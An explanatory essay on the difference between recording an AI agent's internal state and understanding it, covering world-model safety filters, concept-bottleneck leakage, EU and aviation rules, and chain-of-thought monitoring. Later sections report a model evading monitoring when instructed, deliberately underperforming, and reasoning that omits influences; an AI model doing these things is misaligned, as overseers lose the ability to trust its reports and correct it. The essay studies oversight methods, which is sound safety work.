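It would help if the lander could detect its own false beliefs. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) describes a Dreamer agent that uses its world model to imagine where each proposed action might lead, and replaces actions that lead to unsafe states too often. In a grid world with a new layout in each episode, this cut average safety violations per episode from 33.7 to 4.5. A similar safeguard that looked ahead in the true simulator had no violations. He and colleagues point out that their method's safety depends on how faithfully the learned model captures the real environment.

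The learned model tends to be least accurate in unfamiliar situations. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a world model in which a robot near failure suddenly appeared to jump to a safe position. It proposes accounting for the model's uncertainty, which is usually measured by how much several separately trained predictors disagree.

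Berger and colleagues found that disagreement can fall as imagined sequences go wrong, which is a problem for this remedy. They let the RSSM imagine 50 steps at a time and compared the imagined body positions with those in the true simulator. The error grew even when the starting states were familiar, and disagreement stayed low throughout. When the starting states were unfamiliar, disagreement soon fell to the same low level.

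For comparison, Berger and colleagues looked at a model that predicts physical measurements directly, without images. When it started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable and its uncertainty stayed high, so its failure was much easier to notice. The RSSM's imagined sequences looked normal and tended to overestimate the reward. Berger and colleagues suspect the cause is how models like the RSSM build their latent states, in which case better measures of uncertainty won't be enough to fix the problem.

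Disagreement can still be useful despite their results, because it reflected uncertainty about the next step. Fresh images also kept the RSSM's predictions accurate from familiar starts and reduced its errors from unfamiliar ones. For the lander, a jump in disagreement during a normal descent would be a good reason to distrust the process model. If dust blocked the radar near the surface, however, disagreement could drop and the alarm could stop while the altitude belief drifted further from the truth.

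Disagreement between the predictors may not reveal a false touchdown signal. The signal could move x into a region that represents a landed craft, which the predictors have learned well from thousands of successful landings. They would then agree that the craft had landed when it hadn't. Berger and colleagues didn't test false sensor signals, so this is a prediction. But Kim and colleagues found similar misplaced confidence when a robot poured from an opaque bottle full of rice. A world model with only colour images gave a spill a probability below 20 per cent in more than half of the action sequences that went on to cause one. With a touch sensor as well, the model made this mistake only once.

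### Claiming that no other false belief exists

Even if the engineer locates the touchdown belief and monitors it perfectly, the lander may have another false belief that she hasn't thought of. To rule this out, she would need a complete account of what in x affects the lander's commands, and no general method can show that an account of a trained network is complete.

Engineers can't prove that they have found every flaw in an ordinary machine either, so they shouldn't claim to have done so for a machine or a network. They can make a weaker claim without knowing what the beliefs in x are. With the altimeter interlock, no false belief in x can shut down the engines above 2 metres, as long as the altimeter and the interlock work. But each hazard would need its own safeguard, and some hazards, such as choosing a bad landing site among boulders, are hard to guard against with a simple rule.

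Another approach is to build the network so that the account is complete from the start. A concept bottleneck model predicts a set of named concepts from its input and computes its output from those predictions alone. A lander's network might use altitude, speed, tilt and contact as its concepts. If no other information reached the output, the engineer could read the whole process model from these four numbers and change any part of it by hand.

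In practice, other information does get past them. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) explains that a concept's predicted value can carry more than the probability that the concept is present. Suppose the contact value is 0.02 in still air and 0.04 in a crosswind. An engineer would read both as "no contact", but the rest of the network could use the difference to correct for the wind. If she set the value to 0 by hand, she would unknowingly remove the information about the wind. Requiring every concept to be exactly 0 or 1 weakens this leakage but doesn't eliminate it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) concludes that leakage makes these models harder to interpret and harder to correct by intervention.

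Researchers now dispute whether leakage is always harmful, as the title of *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) indicates. Leakage that improves predictions may be welcome in a model that sorts photographs, but if an engineer claims that the named variables are the whole process model, any leakage that affects the commands makes that claim false.

Concept bottlenecks have further problems in agents. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation that uses them in reinforcement learning, assumes that concepts are easy to perceive and define. It leaves open whether concepts that depend on one another could cause enough leakage to make the bottleneck pointless. In an agent with a memory, information can also bypass the bottleneck through the stored state. If the lander's unlabelled recurrent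 state still passes from step to step and helps to compute the concepts, the stored vibration can later produce a false value for contact, and the engineer would see that value but not its source.

A bottleneck also doesn't guarantee that its concepts mean anything to people. *Prism* (2026) describes an agent that plays Go through a bottleneck of numbered concepts. The bottleneck didn't measurably harm its play, and the agent won all its test games against the program GnuGo. Concept C16 was active in 15.4 per cent of positions. When the researchers replaced the agent's moves in those positions with random ones, its win rate fell to 51.8 per cent. This shows that good moves matter in those positions, but not what C16 represents. *Prism* also includes a more direct test, which assigns a different concept to the same position to see whether the move changes.

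Named variables would still make the engineer's work much easier, because she could test a few of them for the touchdown belief before searching through hundreds of unlabelled numbers. But the belief could still be false, as it was in the original lander, whose touchdown variable was clearly named.

### When the agent is the controlled process

The overseers' process model of the lander might also be wrong. Analyzing it involves the same four tasks but requires less access to the agent, because people hold the beliefs being analyzed.

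In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analyse the organisation around an agent. Their example is a typical AI company, reconstructed from public documents, whose engineers use an AI agent to write code for the company's own systems. They applied STPA and two related methods, one for finding gaps in published safety plans and another for finding how ordinary variation in people's work can erode safeguards. They say this kind of analysis complements work on the model itself, since testing a model can't establish who is responsible for stopping it.

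Their study shows that analysts don't need access to an agent's latent state to suggest many ways its overseers could be wrong. With help from a language model, they wrote roughly 250 loss scenarios and grouped them into a few dozen types. In some, the overseers have correct information but misjudge it, for example because they stopped checking an agent's work after it built up a good record. In others, the information is late, out of date or false, or it measures something that only correlates with what the overseers need to know.

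The timing of an overseer's information matters as much as its content. In the company described, about 30 minutes can pass between the end of an agent's session and a human review of a suspicious case. An agent that issues a command every ten seconds could issue 180 more in that time. An overseer with an accurate reading of what the agent was doing half an hour ago might therefore still have a false belief about what it is doing now.

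Carlucci and colleagues based their analysis on public documents. They don't claim that any of their scenarios has happened, and they accept that other analysts might produce a different list. Analysts need only a list of candidates to suppose that something is wrong, but an organisation would need its own records to find out which candidates are real.

Investigators can usually explain an overseer's false belief using records and interviews. Suppose a reviewer approves harmful code because she read the agent's explanation alongside it and looked only for what the explanation had led her to expect. Investigators can learn this by interviewing her and checking what was on her screen. They need interpretability only if they also want to know why the explanation was misleading. The agent may have misunderstood its own code, or it may have internally represented the code as harmful but described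 it as safe.

Without settling that question, the company could fix the review process by having reviewers read the code before the explanation. But it also has to decide whether to keep using the agent, and the answer matters a great deal to that decision.

To check their beliefs about an agent while it is working, overseers need a reading of whatever those beliefs are about. They can look up the agent's permissions directly, and they can test its abilities unless it deliberately underperforms. Its goals are harder to check because two different goals can lead to the same behaviour in every test. A reading from inside the agent may then be the only warning before it acts differently. As with the touchdown belief, that reading needs known error rates.

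Those error rates can become outdated as soon as the agent changes. Barrett and colleagues list changes from further learning and model updates among the things overseers can misunderstand about an agent, and Carlucci and colleagues describe a company that upgrades its agent but keeps monitors tuned to the old one. Conformal calibration would have the same problem, since dangerous examples from the old agent may not resemble those from the new one. The overseers would have to collect new examples and reset the threshold.

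A claim that the overseers have no dangerous false beliefs about the agent would require a complete account of the agent, and it wouldn't stay true for long without maintenance. Carlucci and colleagues describe how exceptions to permissions accumulate, how staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and how code changes increase while the number of reviewers stays the same. These changes can make the overseers' beliefs about their safeguards false even if the agent never changes.

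As with the lander's interlock, the company can reduce its dependence on such a claim by limiting what the agent can do. Carlucci and colleagues recommend giving it only the permissions its current task requires. Someone must also have the authority to tighten these limits. In the published safety plans, they found a named role that can approve temporary use of a model before its full audit, but no named role that can pause or restrict a model already in use. They add that companies may have assigned this authority without disclosing it.

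## Where do safety arguments confuse observability with interpretability?

Reading an agent's belief and understanding it require different evidence, so a safety argument that uses one as proof of the other is missing a step. Readers often fill in that step without noticing. They can draw five inferences of this kind from laws, company safety documents and research papers, though the inferences are seldom explicit.

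### "We recorded it, so we understand it"

The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for recording and for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that identify people remotely by their faces. In the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)". The logs should help people spot risky situations and monitor the system in use. Article 13 requires enough transparency for a deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to interpret its output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, override it and stop it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logging duty applies from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because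 they belong to already regulated products.

None of these articles describes a log as an explanation. Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An investigator could learn from such a log that the system matched a photograph to the wrong person at 14:05 and that two officers confirmed the match, but not which facial features the network had responded to.

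The word "interpret" leaves more room for confusion. Article 13 calls for a description of the mechanisms that let deployers "properly collect, store and interpret the logs", but the articles don't specify whether interpreting a log means knowing that code 17 stands for a failed match or knowing why the match failed. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, part of the Act's non-binding preamble, sets the more ambitious aim that deployers should be able to "understand how the AI system works". A company could probably comply with the articles by labelling its log entries well and still not meet the recital's aim.

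The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates observability from interpretability more clearly in its concept paper on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an application produces its results. In objective EXP-03, it asks the company seeking approval to identify methods of explanation. In a separate objective, EXP-09, it asks the company to record the data "necessary to explain, post operations, the behaviour of the AI-based system". A company therefore can't meet EXP-03 just by keeping good records.

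However, EASA places both under explainability, and a hurried reader could mistake "necessary to explain" for "sufficient to explain". The data is sufficient only if someone has a method for turning it into an explanation. EASA's examples include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected an output. It calls the examples illustrative because they apply mainly to image-processing networks, and it describes explanation as a key area of current research. The sensible reading of EXP-09 is that companies should keep the data now because nobody will be able to explain an accident without it.

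The record may not even be enough to recover the internal state. For accident investigations, EASA asks for enough information to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs. An engineer who has the weights can recover the internal state from that sequence if the network has no memory and makes no random choices. The sequence is not enough for the warehouse robot, because it draws $z_t$ at random.

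This gap is cheap to close. In the 2020 Dreamer design, $z_t$ takes up at most 160 bits, or 20 bytes. At ten steps a second, a log of the random draws would grow by

$$20 \times 36{,}000 = 720{,}000 \text{ bytes per hour}$$

which is less than a typical phone photograph. With the weights, the starting state, the actions and these draws, the engineer could recalculate every $h_t$ without the images, as long as her computer did the arithmetic in the same way as the robot's. She would then have the whole of x, but she would still have to find out what it represented.

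EASA is turning its guidance into formal specifications. It opened a public consultation on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA presents the proposal as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In a later paper for the UN's aviation body, EASA says explanations should be "fit for the safety and operational context". The final specifications would be clearer if they stated, for each type of system, whether a recorder must store the internal state, enough data to recalculate it, or neither.

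### "It behaves as if it believed X, so it believes X"

Suppose the warehouse robot brakes at the entrance to an aisle. Does it believe that someone is there? Treat it, for the sake of argument, as if it weighed two costs. Let p be the probability that its latent state assigns to a person being in the aisle, c the cost it attaches to hitting someone, and b the cost it attaches to stopping. It brakes when

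$$pc > b, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{b}{c}$$

If the robot counts a collision as twice as bad as a stop, braking shows that p, the probability it assigns to the aisle not being clear, is above one half. If it counts a collision as a thousand times as bad, p could be only just above 0.001, and the robot may represent the aisle as almost certainly clear. Someone who sees the robot brake therefore can't infer its belief without assuming something about its goals, or the reverse.

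The same difficulty affects claims about the goals of language models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, includes the claim that "GPT‑6 Astra is better aligned than GPT‑5.6 Sol", an earlier OpenAI model. "Aligned" often means that a model has the goals its developers intended, which is a claim about its internal state. OpenAI's evidence is about behaviour. In new evaluations, Astra was better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

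It takes one premise to get from flags to behaviour and another to get from behaviour to goals. Let m be the rate at which a model misbehaves and d the share of that misbehaviour that receives a flag. If we ignore false alarms, the rate of flags is md, so

$$\frac{m_{\text{Astra}}}{m_{\text{Sol}}} \times \frac{d_{\text{Astra}}}{d_{\text{Sol}}} \approx \frac{1}{2}$$

If the flagging process caught the same share of both models' misbehaviour, Astra misbehaved half as often as Sol. If it caught 80 per cent of Sol's and only 40 per cent of Astra's, the two models misbehaved equally often. Nothing in the overview suggests that detection fell that far in ordinary work. But OpenAI reports in the same document that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, so it's worth checking whether the detection rate stayed the same. Human reviewers could do this by examining a random sample of unflagged tasks from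 each model.

More tests of the same kind wouldn't let OpenAI infer Astra's goals from its behaviour, as with the robot that met only workers in high-visibility vests. Sample size also matters. Even if the flagging had been perfect and Astra had received no flags in 54,000 tasks, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the rate of serious misbehaviour would be 1 in 18,000 similar tasks.

OpenAI's claim is much easier to defend if "better aligned" means only that Astra behaved better than Sol in these tests. Many customers mainly need to know that, and OpenAI supplements the tests by monitoring Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users have it use tools. To support the stronger claim about goals, OpenAI would need to run tests that Astra doesn't recognise as tests and in which a model with other goals would act differently, or find a representation of the goal inside the network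 and show that it drives behaviour.

### "It says so, so it thinks so"

A language model's written reasoning seems to offer a way round this problem, because the text gives reasons before the model acts. The text is part of the model's state, so anyone who reads all of it knows that part exactly, as the theorem of Liu and colleagues implies. Whether the text describes the computation that led to the answer is a question of interpretability.

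A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning works as a sensor for the rest of the model's state only if the computation that matters passes through the text and the words play the role in the model that a human reader would assume.

Experimenters can measure how often a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

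As an invented example, suppose the model switches to the hinted answer in 200 of 1,000 questions, and in 20 of 1,000 when the experimenters repeat the question without a hint. The hint then accounts for about 180 switches. If the reasoning includes an acknowledgement of the hint's influence in 54 of those, the disclosure rate is 54/180, or 30 per cent. Anthropic researchers ran experiments of this kind in 2025 and found that reasoning models often used a hint without any mention of it in their reasoning.

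Written reasoning can be useful to a monitor even when the disclosure rate is low. A model can use a hint without mentioning it, but it may need to write out its reasoning to work through a twenty-step plan. The monitor might therefore catch an elaborate scheme even if it misses a small bias.

In mid-2025, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues helped write a paper on this kind of monitoring. According to the technology site Gizmodo, they argued that it was valuable but "fragile". A developer could accidentally lose it by changing how a model is trained or how much the model can compute without writing.

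OpenAI's overview for Astra describes a loss of this kind: "GPT‑6 Astra's monitorability has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol." OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, including in tests where it deliberately underperformed. OpenAI saw no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text and suggests the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

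A model may make fewer incriminating statements because it misbehaves less, or because it misbehaves just as much but writes less of it down. The tests in which Astra underperformed avoid this ambiguity, because the testers had told it to underperform and so knew what an informative chain of thought should have revealed. These tests show what Astra can do when instructed, but not that it conceals anything without instruction. OpenAI acknowledges that its findings come largely from such tests, and reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall.

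Architecture could widen the gap between what a model writes and what it computes. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which pass their activations through the same layers several times before producing each token. For example, a 50-layer network that runs through its layers four times does 200 layers' worth of computation per token. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune worried less about monitoring Astra's own reasoning than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

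Before treating written reasoning as a sensor, an overseer should know how often it misses what he is looking for, in the current model and on the tasks that matter to him. He can also edit the text to test whether the model uses it. If changing an intermediate result from 30 to 40 raises the final answer by 10, the model was using what it had written. If the answer stays the same, the model may have worked it out elsewhere. OpenAI similarly concludes from Astra's results that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

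### "It is a black box, so we can only test it"

An outside evaluator with black-box access can't see a model's weights or activations. Researchers also call a network a black box when they can see all these values but can't explain them.

Senczyszyn and colleagues use the term in this second sense in *RL-STPA*. They write that reinforcement learning results in "a black-box control model" and conclude that "a radically different approach must be taken", which for them means testing the drone phase by phase. They had trained the drone's network themselves, so they could have recorded every activation, but they lacked an interpretation of the activations.

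Their argument assumes that a partial interpretation wouldn't have helped. They are right that they can't fully interpret the network's decisions, but they didn't need a full interpretation to find out whether the drone misjudged its distance from the tree, which their flights left open. The simulator provides the true distance at every moment, so they could have trained a probe for distance on that data, compared its readings in successful and failed flights, and changed the activations to see whether the drone turned away earlier. If experiments like this failed repeatedly, that would be good evidence for their assumption. They can reasonably reply that behavioural tests are easier to run.

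A third use of the term is in EASA's concept paper, which introduces "learning assurance" as a way of "opening the 'AI black box' as much as practicable". Learning assurance is a planned set of checks that developers have found and corrected the errors in a training process. A company could complete many of these checks, such as whether the training data represents real operating conditions, without examining any of the model's activations.

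| Why people call the system a black box | What they lack | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| It sits behind an interface | Access to its weights and activations | The developer's permission |
| Its developers can't explain its decisions | Knowledge of what its activations represent and do | Probes, interventions and circuits |
| Nobody has checked how it learned | Confidence in its data and training | Learning assurance |

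People who confuse these meanings may ask for the wrong remedy. An evaluator who needs to record a model's activations gains little from a circuit diagram published by the developer, and more access doesn't help a developer who already has the activations.

Researchers sometimes also use "interpretability" to cover observability. Liu and colleagues place their 2024 preprint within the interpretability of language models, although its main results concern whether text determines a model's state. The preprint includes a corollary that language models are reconstructible "in the space of meanings". A "meaning" here is only a set of texts that the model treats alike, so the corollary is not about understanding, although it sounds that way. Someone could identify the set from one of its members without knowing what the text was about.

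The label "interpretability" is harmless if it covers any study of a network's internals, but citing the corollary as evidence that people understand what a language model is doing would be misleading. That claim requires separate evidence about what the activations represent and how the model uses them.

### "We can't interpret it, so we can't oversee it"

The best-known case for interpretability as a safety measure is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He argues that many of the risks of AI come from its opacity. Training could produce a model that deceives people, and in a footnote he writes that "external behavior is not reliable" for detecting this, because deception is what testers are looking for. He compares such tests to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. He thought very powerful AI systems could arrive within a couple of years,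 and called it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

His long-term aim is a kind of brain scan that would very probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic's goal for 2027 as "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He acknowledged that much work remained. Anthropic had found over 30 million features, which are combinations of neurons that correspond to recognisable concepts, in a medium-sized model. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case Anthropic had found at most about 3 per cent of the total.

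Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had once held a similar view, published a reply in the same year. He first aimed it at the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, but revised the framing because Amodei hadn't explicitly said that. Nanda agrees that a sophisticated model could fake good behaviour, but objects that people hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. Interpretability tools introduce errors, and networks store many concepts in overlapping combinations of the same neurons. Researchers who find no sign of deception can't be sure they didn't miss it. Nanda doubts that, without a breakthrough, either approach will be highly reliable for AI far more capable than people. By "highly reliable" he means something like a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe.

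Nanda doesn't want researchers to abandon interpretability. He recommends combining it with other imperfect methods, such as using another model to read the chain of thought, or questioning several copies of a model separately and looking for inconsistencies. The value of combining them depends on whether they fail in the same cases. Suppose three detectors each miss 10 per cent of deceptive acts. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss the same act is

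$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

which would meet the 99.9 per cent standard for detection. But suppose that half of each detector's misses are acts that all three miss. The combined miss rate is then about 5 per cent, fifty times higher. A method that reads activations could be valuable even with a mediocre score of its own, as long as it catches acts that the other methods miss. False alarms add up as well. If each detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent acts, and they do so independently, together they flag about 3 per cent.

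Both men are discussing how to detect deception, which is only part of oversight. Concluding "we can't oversee it" from "we can't interpret it" requires assuming that overseers can't control an agent without understanding its internals. Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't rely on that assumption. It describes overseers who know what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies and can press a stop button. The altimeter interlock on the lander would prevent a fatal engine shutdown even if nobody could explain any of the numbers in the lander's state.

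The inference is stronger for agents that could recognise and defeat such measures, or whose harmful acts are hard to spot and impossible to reverse. Amodei is mainly concerned with agents like these.

Exercises with planted faults could provide evidence on this point. Amodei describes one in which a team at Anthropic gave a model a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and several other teams looked for it. More than one team succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. This shows that the tools can help, but not how much. To measure this, organisers could divide many teams at random, give only half of them access to the model's internals, and compare how often each half finds the flaw. They should also include some models with no flaw, to count false alarms. If the teams without access did just as well, it would be hard to argue that oversight depends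 on interpretability, at least for flaws of that kind.

### Which state, from which outputs, in whose vocabulary?

Suppose a company defends itself after the warehouse collision by saying, "The logs show that the robot knew the worker was there." Three questions would help a reader test this claim.

The company might use "state" to mean the robot's latent state at the moment of the collision, its latent state two seconds earlier, or its camera image. The latent state x may never have encoded a worker who was visible in the camera image, or may have lost that information before the robot chose its action.

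The company should say which outputs it uses to infer the robot's state, because it can't be sure which state the robot was in unless the logs contain x itself or the random draws. It should also say who can check its answer, since an outside investigator without the weights would have to trust the company's result.

"Knew" and "worker" are the company's words. The network may have represented a moving obstacle, a patch of bright yellow, or something nobody has a name for. A probe labelled "worker" that responds to bright yellow would support the company's claim in every test where the workers wore yellow vests. EASA's concept paper says that an explanation has to suit its audience, because details of a model's inner workings that help a developer may mean nothing to a user. Here the audience includes the injured worker, who may reasonably ask why a robot that "knew" he was there didn't stop.
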